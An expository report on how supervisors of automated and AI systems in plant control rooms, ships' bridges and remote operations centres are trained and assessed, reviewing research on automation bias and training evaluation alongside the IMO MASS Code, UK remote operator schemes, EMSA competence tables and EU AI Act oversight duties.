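# Training and competence of people who supervise AI in industry and shipping

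## What supervising automation involves and how training for it is judged

Chemical plants, power stations, mines and ships run under automatic control for much of the day. Machinery holds a temperature, steers a course or meters fuel, and a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. That person is the supervisor, whether their job title is operator, officer of the watch or something else. The role is older than AI. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do, because a system that is working well needs only occasional fine-tuning.

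Newer installations add AI, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Supervisors must still watch it and overrule it when necessary, but its faults can differ. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the new difficulties that a model's accuracy can drift over time and that its workings are opaque. Most measurements of supervisors still come from conventional automation. Employers pay for classroom warnings, team courses and simulator exercises, and each can be judged by whether the people who took it catch more faults than those who did not.

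### Three workplaces and four steps

In a process-plant control room, a few operators watch screens showing hundreds of readings. Control loops do the routine work. In each loop, a sensor measures something and a controller moves a valve to keep the measurement at its target. The operators change targets, answer alarms and take over by hand when the process behaves abnormally. On a ship's bridge in open water, an autopilot holds the heading or follows a planned track while an electronic chart shows the ship's position from a satellite receiver. The officer of the watch looks out of the window, watches the radar and is supposed to check that the chart is right.

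A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place from which people monitor or control maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) without being on board. These ships can operate to some degree without human interaction. A remote operator sees a ship only through cameras, radar and data that arrive over a communications link, and may look after several ships.

The job has the same four steps in each place.

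| Step | Plant control room | Ship's bridge | Remote operations centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Scan temperatures, pressures, valve positions and the alarm list | Compare the charted position with radar, water depth and the view outside | Watch pictures, radar and engine data from each ship, and the state of the link |
| Notice | See that a cooling valve has crept open while the temperature stayed flat | See that the measured depth disagrees with the chart | See that a camera picture has frozen, or that a ship is making an unplanned turn |
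| Diagnose | Work out whether pipes have fouled, the cooling water has warmed or the valve reading is wrong | Work out whether the satellite position, the chart or the depth sounder is wrong | Work out whether the trouble lies in the ship, its sensors or the link |
| Intervene | Cut the feed, control the valve by hand or shut down | Steer by hand, slow down, call the master | Take control, order the ship to stop or alert anyone on board |

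An alarm can help a supervisor notice a problem, but it helps much less with diagnosis, which requires knowledge of the process and its recent behavior. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants that researchers on AI oversight still cite, that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called by an alarm to an automated plant has no time to do this and must act on very little information. A remote operator who turns to a ship after an hour of not thinking about it is presumably in the same position.

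### Four terms for what goes wrong

Bainbridge warned in general terms that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for its effects until the process is beyond control. For example, a controller might hold the temperature of a heat-producing chemical reactor steady by adjusting a valve on the cooling water. If deposits build up in the cooling pipes over some weeks, the same flow of water removes less heat, and the controller compensates by opening the valve from 40 per cent to 60 and then to 90. The temperature stays steady, so an alarm that responds only to temperature does not sound.

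A supervisor who misses the problem because the automation gave no alert makes an *omission error*. The valve position was on the screen, but nothing prompted the supervisor to look at it. Suppose the plant also has an AI aid that suggests production rates, and it recommends feeding the reactor faster because the temperature is steady. The recommendation is wrong, because with the valve at 90 per cent there is hardly any cooling left for the extra heat. A supervisor who accepts it makes a *commission error*, which means following a wrong recommendation from the automation.

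*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, whatever the outcome. If the record of this cooling system justifies checking the valve every two hours and the supervisor checks it once a shift, the supervisor is complacent, even on shifts when nothing is wrong. A supervisor who checks every two hours but misses a fault that develops within forty minutes is not complacent. An accident alone therefore cannot establish complacency. An investigator also needs a standard for how much checking would have been right.

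*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and it appears in both omission and commission errors. At the reactor, the operator relied on the silent alarm instead of looking at the valve, and on the aid's recommendation instead of calculating the remaining cooling.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias and treated them as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring the automation. Both effects occur in experts as well as beginners. From the studies available in 2010, they also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experiments on failure exposure, in which trainees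 practise with automation that someone has made to fail, are directly relevant to these conclusions.

### Why experience teaches the job poorly

If one kind of cooling failure occurs every five years at a plant with five shift teams, each supervisor will see it about once in twenty-five years. Supervisors get feedback on their checking almost as rarely, because skipping a check on a reliable system nearly always has the same result as making it. A long career with few failures is therefore more likely to teach supervisors to skip checks than to make them.

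Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skill to control a process when they don't use it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may perform like a novice when taking over, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction a minute earlier. People also retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they come to understand a process by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge therefore expected people to retain little from classroom theory without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, which many of today's supervisors have never done.

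Bainbridge cited laboratory work from 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms are therefore needed, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm has failed. The traditional remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also did not think a plant should raise the failure rate of its live automation to keep operators awake, since they would stop trusting it.

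The remaining option is to practise away from the live process. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She supports her argument with scattered studies but no trial of training. She also concedes that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so exercises have to teach general strategies for finding out what is wrong. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect people who hand work over to AI to lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Drift also means that what a supervisor learned about a model's weak spots last year may no longer hold.

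### Levels at which training can succeed

Most discussion of whether training works still follows a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959 and 1960, with four levels: reactions, learning, behaviour and results. Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, refined it by separating the skill that trainees demonstrate during training from what they later do on the job. Adapted to supervisors, and to a course on loss of cooling, the levels are these:

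- **Satisfaction:** the trainees liked the course, or thought it useful.
- **Knowledge and attitudes:** they can explain why a valve would creep open, and they say that they trust the controller less blindly.
- **Behaviour in a simulator:** they catch a seeded fault, one that the instructor planted to see whether they would notice.
- **Results at work:** they catch the real thing at four in the morning, and the plant has fewer upsets.

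Competence here means a demonstrated ability to do a task to a stated standard, so people can show it only in a simulator or at work. A certificate or a good exam mark is a different kind of evidence. Employers mostly collect the cheapest kind, which is trainees' reactions to the course. According to American trade-association figures from the mid-1990s, quoted by Alliger and colleagues, firms asked for reactions in over 90 per cent of courses, tested learning in about a third and looked at behaviour on the job in about a tenth.

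Alliger and colleagues pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies of workplace training of all sorts to see how well one level predicts another. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing a person's score on one measure doesn't help in guessing the other. The average correlation was 0.02 between liking a course and knowing its content at the end, and 0.11 between that knowledge and later job performance. Skill demonstrated in training predicted job performance slightly better, at 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation between people. Trainees' own opinion of how useful the course would be predicted it just as well (0.18, from three correlations). Alliger and colleagues suggest this is because trainees know what their workplace will let them apply.

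These figures have two weaknesses. First, some measures covered different content from the training, which in itself lowers a correlation. The average correlation was 0.16 when both measures stayed close to the course content and 0.04 when one of them did not. Second, none of this research was about catching faults in automation.

A second meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of training in organizations* by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, found nearly the same average benefit at every level: 0.63 standard deviations for learning, 0.62 for behaviour and 0.62 for results. But those averages pool different sets of studies, with 234 estimates for learning and only 26 for results, and people may well measure results mainly where they expect to find some. Grossman (2011) reports that the effects shrank substantially when Arthur and colleagues compared learning with subsequent behaviour. Similar averages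 also don't show that trainees who learn more perform better, because a course can raise the average at every level even when a trainee's quiz score barely predicts how that trainee will perform on shift.

There are particular reasons to expect losses between levels when supervisors are trained. A supervisor can know that valves may mask a fault and still not look at the valve. Simulator sessions are also short, with an instructor present and everybody suspecting that something is about to fail, and none of this is true of a night shift. The carrying over of training to the real job is called *transfer*, and it is the hardest part to observe. Suppose that untrained supervisors miss 40 per cent of faults and trained ones 20 per cent, a large improvement. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a study needs roughly 80 real faults in each group to have a good chance of detecting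 it. If a supervisor meets one fault every five years, the study needs about 800 working years of records for the two groups together. Researchers therefore work in simulators, and readers have to judge how far the findings apply to the real job.

### What a good test of training needs

The first requirement for judging training is a control group. People tend to do better the second time they take a test, even without training in between, so an improvement after a course proves little by itself. The control group should have spent the same amount of time on a plausible alternative, ideally an ordinary version of the same course.

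The faults must also come as a surprise. Airline pilots practise emergencies in a fairly fixed set of scenarios, and *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2015) reports a simulator study of whether such practice prepares them for real emergencies. Landman (2018) cites this work for the view that skills learned this way are "brittle", meaning that they hold up in predictable tests but may fail in novel situations.

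Landman's own experiment shows how to build surprise into training. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten were told which failure to expect. The other ten were told only that something would go wrong, and their failures varied from run to run. All twenty then flew a circuit with unannounced failures in a combination they had not practised. The group with unpredictable practice understood the situation better and performed better. Two further tests, one of plain handling skill and one with an unrelated instrument fault, showed no significant difference between the groups, so it is unlikely that one group had better pilots or was harder to startle.

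During practice, the same group had been slower to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two courses by performance in training would have picked the wrong one. However, each group had only ten pilots, and hands-on flying differs from monitoring systems from a control room.

Landman tested the pilots in the same session as the practice, so the study doesn't show how much they would have retained after six months. A supervisor may need the skill years after the course, so a test should come after a delay, preferably one as long as the interval between refresher courses. Alliger and colleagues found only two studies that related knowledge at the end of training to knowledge later. The average correlation was 0.35, which means the people who know most on the last day are often not the ones who know most afterwards.

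A test should also count false alarms, because a supervisor who overrides the automation at every opportunity catches every fault but is useless. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The standard measure for such tasks accounts for both hits and false alarms: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who catches 90 per cent of faults but also intervenes in 60 per cent of healthy situations scores about 1.0, while someone who catches 70 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms scores about 1.8. Training that only makes people more suspicious raises both rates and can leave *d′* unchanged.

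### Where training fits among the conditions for effective oversight

Laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require human oversight of AI but do not settle what makes it effective. After a research seminar in 2025, Gaube and colleagues defined oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a qualified person at a console is not enough by itself.

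Their conditions closely match the four steps of the job. Monitoring requires the relevant information to be available in time. Noticing and diagnosing require the supervisor to detect that information and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill, willingness to act and a correct picture of the situation, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available without unacceptable losses. Training can help with detection, interpretation and the skill to intervene. It cannot supply a missing reading or grant permission to stop production, and the employer's incentives can work against it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that favour quick acceptance of AI outputs.

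The framework came from expert discussion. Its developers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to ships or chemical plants, and they did not measure how much each condition contributes. It still affects how to interpret a training study that finds no benefit. If the reactor's valve position is three menus deep, or if cutting the feed requires a call to a manager who is asleep, trained and untrained supervisors may miss the same faults, however good the course is.

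## What shipping rules require of remote operators

Officers on a ship's bridge work under the training rules of the STCW convention, which governments agreed in 1978. The convention's code has tables of minimum competence for each rank. STCW applies to seafarers who serve on board, but a remote operator may do much the same job from an office without ever boarding the ship.

In May, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted international rules for remote operators as part of its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, so nearly all its provisions use the word "should". It covers cargo ships, and the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, decides whether the ship needs it.

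The Code applies to a ship only if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform. More automation on a conventional bridge does not meet that condition, so STCW alone still covers an officer watching an ordinary autopilot. The Code also applies to each function separately, so a ship may have a full crew for its engines and cargo while people ashore handle its navigation.

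### What chapter 14 asks of operators

The central provision of Chapter 14, on manning, training and watchkeeping, is that remote operators at any level of responsibility should be qualified to a level "not less than" STCW requires (paragraphs 14.2.2 and 14.4.2). STCW separates an operational level, for officers who keep a watch, from a management level, for masters and other senior officers.

The minimum standard is weaker than it appears. In paragraph 14.1.2, IMO says only that a flag state "may" consider STCW standards for roles in a remote operations centre. Under 14.1.3, the state may also treat the centre as an extension of the ship's bridge or engine room, which would bring people on shore under watchkeeping rules written for people on board. The phrase "a level not less than" also seems to allow a state to accept another qualification that it considers equivalent to an STCW certificate.

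Operators should then complete additional training in remote operations and demonstrate their knowledge, understanding, proficiency and experience for evaluation. They should learn how the systems in the centre and on the ship work, and show that they can perform the functions for their level of responsibility. For each new assignment, they must become familiar with the particular ship and centre. An operator who has watched one coastal container ship for two years and moves to another would have to learn the second ship's equipment, procedures and emergency duties.

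If the ship has a crew, the crew and the remote operators should practise emergencies and system failures together. This is the part of chapter 14 closest to failure exposure, but IMO does not specify how often to hold the drills, whether the failures should be a surprise, or whether anyone should record who noticed them. For ships without a crew, the centre takes part in the ship's training and drills "as appropriate".

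Under the chapter, operators should have enough time and information to understand the situation before they take over a watch, and nobody should give them a task they cannot do safely from shore. Only one master at a time is responsible for a ship. The master may work from the centre, but must be on board if anyone else is.

Under paragraph 14.3.4, watchkeeping duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness". This makes whoever designs the job responsible for keeping operators attentive, which is sensible given the limits of human vigilance that Bainbridge described. IMO doesn't explain how to do this, so a centre could rotate operators every half hour, give them regular manual tasks or just display a reminder to stay alert, and claim in each case to have followed the paragraph.

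### Oversight in chapter 8 and competence in chapter 14

IMO describes the supervisor's job most directly in chapter 8. Under paragraph 8.7.1, crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to:

- understand and interpret what the system puts out;
- supervise it and verify its decisions, as appropriate;
- intervene or override it, if required.

Paragraph 8.7.2 adds that operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. This is very demanding for someone who may have had nothing to do for three hours. IMO partly recognises this by saying that operators should also get ample time and enough information to understand the situation. The override for the navigation system should also be simple, independent of the system it controls and immediate in effect (paragraph 16.5), although an immediate override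 helps little if the operator first needs five minutes to work out where the ship is heading.

Chapter 14 does not address these three abilities separately. Its training in how the systems work should help operators interpret outputs, and its emergency drills give them some practice in intervening, but it includes no training in verifying decisions. Verifying a decision means checking what the automation has done while no alarm is sounding, a habit that prevents omission errors.

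The requirement to show "the capacity to perform necessary functions" is broad enough to include all three abilities. A flag state that reads the two chapters together could therefore require operators to be tested on them. But Chapter 14 does not specify a test, a pass standard or how often operators must be reassessed. One state could set a written exam and another could use simulated faults, and both would comply with the Code.

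This is reasonably defensible because the Code is deliberately goal-based and technology-neutral, and few ships of this kind are in service. Detailed tests written in 2026 might not suit the next generation of ships. IMO also expects remote operators to help validate the systems in realistic cases before certification (paragraph 9.12.2). But this validation tests whether the equipment is usable, and operators could take part without being assessed themselves.

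### The timetable to binding rules

The schedule in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) runs to 2032:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee re-establishes a working group to plan an "experience-building phase" for the voluntary Code |
| 2028 | IMO develops the mandatory code from the voluntary one and the results of that phase |
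| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

The framework for gathering experience does not yet exist because the December session is still to come, but its contents will matter for training. If states have to report missed faults and needless interventions, the drafters in 2028 will have some evidence about what operators can do, but they will have much less if states report only certificates and hours served.

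IMO is also reviewing STCW. Either process could eventually produce specific competence requirements for remote operators. Until then, national authorities have to settle the details, and will probably do so differently.

### MGN 703 and small unmanned vessels in the UK

The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) acted before IMO with *MGN 703* (2024), a guidance notice about people who remotely operate unmanned vessels certified under the national Workboat Code. These operators must hold the certificates that the same role would require on a manned workboat. Before their first watch, they must also complete training in remote operations, radio, cyber security, company procedures, and the vessel and control centre they will use.

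An annex lists well over 200 items for the remote operations course, and owners should consider each item as far as it applies to their vessels. Owners must also find and close any gaps in an operator's knowledge, skills and experience before the operator stands a watch. The employer therefore makes much of the judgement about competence. The MCA recommends refreshing the training "as required" but gives no interval.

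The notice gives more concrete guidance on attentiveness than the MASS Code does. Owners planning watches should consider screen fatigue, breaks with fresh air and natural light, overlapping shifts for a proper handover, and regular assessment of each operator's performance. Most of these measures are aimed at tiredness, but a well-rested operator can still stop checking a system that has worked perfectly for months.

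Many of the annex's items require operators to do something, such as assess how reliable their sensor information is or monitor sensors for signs of degradation. But the item on intervening in automated navigation requires them only to explain their responsibility. A long item on equipment failures requires appropriate action "upon detecting" the loss of a sensor, a radio or the steering, so that action starts after the operator has noticed the fault.

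### The UK pilot framework

The MCA went further on 30 June 2025, when it published the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), a voluntary scheme that leaves MGN 703 in force. Until then, the agency had judged operators' training when approving a vessel's safety case or by recognising individual courses, according to its *Introduction to the Remote Operator Pilot Framework* (2025). More than 30 companies, colleges and other organisations took part in the working group behind the scheme, and the MCA plans to review the scheme every year.

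The MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) sets out three phases of training. Candidates must already hold a maritime certificate of competency. They first take an operational course of at least 40 contact hours, and those who pass receive a certificate of proficiency as a remote operator. They then keep watches in a centre for at least 120 hours over at least 15 days and complete a record book, under an assessor with at least 400 hours' experience. A second 40-hour course leads to the management-level certificate, followed by updated training every five years.

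The minimum operational course lasts five days and has to cover 98 competencies, which allows less than 25 minutes for each, including assessment. Providers may run longer courses, and candidates already have seafaring knowledge, but the minimum leaves little time for repeated practice with faults that develop slowly.

The equipment rules are more promising because they give instructors the means to plant a fault and see whether the candidate catches it. Any simulator must be able to reproduce a poor connection, failures in the centre and failures on the vessel. Instructors need pass or fail criteria for practical assessments, and each assessment must have a time limit.

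However, the MCA also requires a full briefing before a simulated assessment, with clear objectives, criteria and conditions. This makes the assessment fairer, but it can easily remove the surprise that a good test needs. An instructor could meet both needs by telling candidates that the exercise tests watchkeeping, without saying whether anything will fail, or what and when. The MCA neither requires nor forbids this.

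### Competence 1.08, the duty to intervene

The 98 competencies are in the operational-level tables of MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*. Each entry has a stated skill, a list of acceptable evidence and one or more criteria for judging the candidate. Entry 1.08 is the only one whose stated skill mentions automated or autonomous functions. It reads as follows, slightly shortened:

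| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Skill | Explain the operator's responsibility to intervene in automated and autonomous functions |
| Criteria | Correctly explains what such a system can and cannot do; correctly recognises when intervention is required |
| Evidence | One or more of: an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training, an examination |

Suppose an unmanned survey vessel is following a planned track and its satellite position starts to drift. On the chart, the autopilot appears to keep the vessel exactly on its track, but the vessel is moving towards shallow water. An examiner could ask when the operator should intervene. A candidate would deserve full marks for answering that the operator should take over when the satellite position disagrees with the radar or the measured depth.

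In a simulator, the instructor could introduce the same drift over twenty minutes, with no alarm, while the candidate dealt with a radio call and a second vessel. The same candidate might never compare the position with the depth. The written question does not test this, because it tells the candidate that the two disagree.

The wording "one or more of" allows an examination to be the only evidence for the second criterion, recognising when intervention is required, even though that criterion sounds like a test of performance. A candidate assessed only by examination has shown knowledge, which Alliger and colleagues found to be a weak predictor of job performance. Entry 9.11, on the manual override, has the same form. The candidate must explain what the override is for and identify situations that require it, but no entry in the table requires the candidate to use one.

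### How much of the table asks for performance

When the 98 entries are sorted by the first verb of the stated skill, 64 require the candidate to define, identify, describe or explain something. The other 34 require an action, such as switching to another data link or putting the vessel into a safe state.

| Subject | Knowledge | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of remote operations, including 1.08 | 15 | 0 |
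| Connection between centre and vessel | 11 | 5 |
| Control of the vessel from the centre | 1 | 3 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 6 | 5 |
| Computer systems and cyber security | 13 | 1 |
| Voyage planning and monitoring | 3 | 4 |
| Situational awareness on watch | 2 | 4 |
| Steering and propulsion | 4 | 2 |
| System failures, including 9.11 | 5 | 6 |
| Security incidents | 1 | 2 |
| Emergencies | 3 | 2 |
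| **Total** | **64** | **34** |

Five entries could be counted as either knowledge or performance. In four of them, the candidate must explain something and also apply, assess or demonstrate it. The fifth, identifying when the vessel has entered a safe state, is arguably a skill of noticing. If all five are counted as performance, knowledge still has a clear majority, with 59 entries to 39.

Knowledge entries are still useful. Operators can't judge a camera picture without knowing what the camera misses in fog, and many knowledge entries have criteria that describe conduct during a watch. The distribution of entries is more worrying than the total, because the duty to oversee automation is in the one group that has no performance entries. The entries for lookout and failure response, where seafaring has long traditions of practical training, lean towards action.

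The same four kinds of evidence are acceptable for all 98 entries. Read literally, this would let a candidate prove on paper the ability to berth a vessel by remote control. The MCA guards against this elsewhere by requiring assessment methods that suit the competence, with practical or simulated exercises where appropriate. It also has to approve each course, and would presumably turn down a provider who proposed to examine berthing in writing. The safeguard is much weaker for 1.08, because a written or oral examination suits a skill that consists of explaining. If 1.08 instead required candidates to intervene when automation fails, the same safeguard would push providers towards using a simulator.

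### The EMSA study and the DNV standard

Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) took a different approach to such a table in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). They began by analysing tasks on three types of ship: a small container feeder, a ferry for vehicles and passengers, and a bulk carrier. Interviews, workshops and observations on board helped them work out which tasks would move to a remote centre, who would do them and what competences these people would need. They considered remotely controlled ships with and without a crew.

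The EMSA curriculum proposes a basic programme of 15 weeks, followed by 15 weeks of in-service training. At 40 hours a week, the taught part alone comes to 600 hours, 15 times the UK minimum. The comparison is a little unfair to the MCA, because its scheme is already available and grew out of work with small vessels, while the EMSA curriculum is a proposal for ships of 30 metres and more. Still, the gap shows how little agreement there is on how much training the job requires.

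The competence tables are in a separate document, *CMOROC Appendix E* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023). Under these tables, navigators at the operational level should be able to take manual control from automated systems in all situations, intervene when critical deviations occur and assess whether sensor values are reliable. They should also check whether the automation is meeting its objectives, which comes close to the verification missing from chapter 14 of the MASS Code. Senior navigators should be able to "get quickly into the loop" and interpret errors correctly when one leads to another.

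EMSA's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres (CMOROC)* (2023) assigns every competence a level on a six-step scale: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Only about a quarter of the roughly 100 entries for operational navigators stop at "understand". Taking over manual control and intervening are both at "analyse". However, the tables have no column for evidence of competence, so their wording alone would not prevent an examiner from testing a takeover in a written exam. The study gives examination formats in its descriptions of the teaching modules.

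In the EMSA summary, navigators monitor a fleet and intervene when something deviates, while senior navigators take over direct remote control in deviations and emergencies. A navigator who notices a fault may therefore have to explain it to the senior navigator who will steer, and testing each of them separately would not reveal a failure in that handover.

Private bodies also set standards. DNV, a classification society (an organisation that surveys and certifies ships against its own technical rules), has a competence standard for remote operators. A flag state or shipowner could adopt such a standard before the mandatory code arrives. As with the public schemes, its value for oversight would depend on whether candidates must catch faults to pass.

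### A seafarer's certificate or a separate qualification

All three public schemes build on seafarers' qualifications. The UK pilot adds a certificate of proficiency to a certificate of competency. Jung and colleagues require an STCW certificate for entry. They concluded that STCW qualifications are "fully necessary (with very few exceptions)" for monitoring an autonomous ship and intervening in its control.

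The main argument for this is that a remotely operated ship must follow the same collision regulations as any other, and its operator still has to judge weather, traffic and stability. Someone who has stood watches on a bridge has seen how a fishing boat behaves when it is hauling its nets and how long a loaded ship takes to turn. Bainbridge's argument about manual skill also supports this. It is practical too, because governments already issue and check these certificates, and crews on board and operators ashore would share the same basic training.

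However, a certificate earned on a bridge may not show that its holder can operate a ship remotely. A remote operator cannot feel the ship roll or hear the engine change pitch, and has to cope with delayed pictures and a connection that may drop. The competencies in the MCA tables include explaining how screens affect an operator's judgement of the vessel's motion. A separate qualification could spend most of its hours on these problems and on supervising automation, and leave out shipboard skills that nobody in the centre uses. It could also admit people from other control rooms. Even the EMSA scheme, which requires navigators and engineers to hold an STCW certificate, accepts other training for the system administrators who monitor the automation.

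If crewless ships become common, remote operators will also be harder to recruit, because fewer people will serve at sea and earn the certificate the job requires. Bainbridge feared a similar problem for automated plants.

At present, the case for requiring a seafarer's certificate is stronger for remote operators who navigate large ships, because many of their tasks are the same as a seafarer's. Jung and colleagues derived the requirement by comparing tasks with the STCW tables. This comparison can show that the knowledge is relevant, but finding out whether certificate holders notice more automation faults than well-trained people without a certificate would take experiments with both groups. Operators would still need a separate test of their ability to catch faults, whether or not they hold the certificate.

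Under paragraph 14.5.1 of the MASS Code, a flag state may accept remote experience as equivalent to sea service when an operator revalidates a certificate, and the MCA already considers remote watches for this purpose. IMO does not extend this provision to earning a first certificate. Without the provision, experienced operators might have to return to sea just to keep their certificates. But it is based on time served, so an operator could renew after several hundred uneventful watches despite having checked the automation less carefully each year.

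## What industrial rules require of people who oversee AI

No single convention sets out who may stand a watch in a control room on land, as STCW does for ships. The skills a supervisor there must have depend on the country, the industry and sometimes the machine. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply across industries. Some fall on *providers*, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and others on *deployers*, which use one in their work. An electricity company that buys an AI system to help run its network is a deployer, and the operators who watch that system carry out the human oversight that the Act requires.

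### Three duties in the AI Act

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which is roughly the knowledge and skill to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The EU softened this duty in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and where the system will be used. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

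The old duty was also qualified, but it specified a result, so an inspector could at least ask whether the staff knew enough, whereas now the inspector can ask only what the employer did. An employer that showed its operators an hour of video could plausibly claim to have complied, even if they remembered none of it.

The Act's duties on human oversight apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online guide to the Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

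- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The first item covers noticing a fault, which the training provisions for remote ship operators largely leave out, but it places the duty on the provider. At the reactor with the fouled cooling pipes, a provider could meet it by displaying the valve position beside the temperature and explaining in the manual what it means when the valve slowly moves. The provider cannot control whether the operator looks at the display. The second item requires only awareness.

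The European Commission text sets a stricter rule for AI systems that identify people remotely from a face or another bodily feature. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This makes checking a specific task that someone performs and can record. Article 14 contains no such requirement for industrial systems.

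The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duty on employers. Its second paragraph requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It lists competence separately from training, so a record of attendance should not be enough. Gaube and colleagues also identified conditions that correspond to authority and support, such as permission to stop production. How much the duty requires depends on what is "necessary", which the deployer has to judge first. The next paragraph also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

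### When the oversight duties start and which plants they reach

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4 in its softened form | 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
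| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery, under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The critical infrastructure category here covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI safety component in a power station could therefore fall under the December 2027 date. Chemical works are not on the list, but their AI may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under the EU law that covers the product. In that case, the 2028 date applies. The Commission's guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

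The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the recitals, which explain the law's aims, a system meant solely for performance optimisation or user assistance has no safety function. The provider of the AI aid that recommended feeding the reactor faster would presumably describe it as a production optimiser, so it would not qualify by its intended purpose. It might still qualify because a wrong recommendation could overheat the reactor, but the provider could reply that the operator and the shutdown system are there to prevent this. An aid that makes commission errors more likely could thus fall outside the oversight duties.

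The duties also do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model. A network company could therefore install a system in 2029 that its maker first sold in 2027 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign competent overseers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

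### What would count as proof of competence

Article 26 does not specify an examination, a pass mark or an interval for reassessment. Harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, are unlikely to specify them either. The standards are late, and under the Act they address the requirements for AI systems, so a company can use one to show that its system allows good oversight but not that its overseers are competent.

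ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international management standard published in 2023, requires organisations that develop or use AI to determine what competence their staff need and to keep documented evidence that they have it. That competence can be based on education, training or experience, so a file of diplomas and course records may satisfy an auditor.

Guidance from the Commission is more promising. The European Union's Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but sets no deadline for them, while guidelines on the overlap with product law are due by August 2027. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to support AI literacy, and a board of national representatives to recommend common objectives. These will help employers design courses, but employers still have no duty to bring individuals up to a set level.

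### Supervisors of autonomous machines

The Omnibus changed which law applies to AI in machinery, as well as the date. High-risk AI in machines now falls almost entirely outside the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and four other articles on matters such as quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 26.

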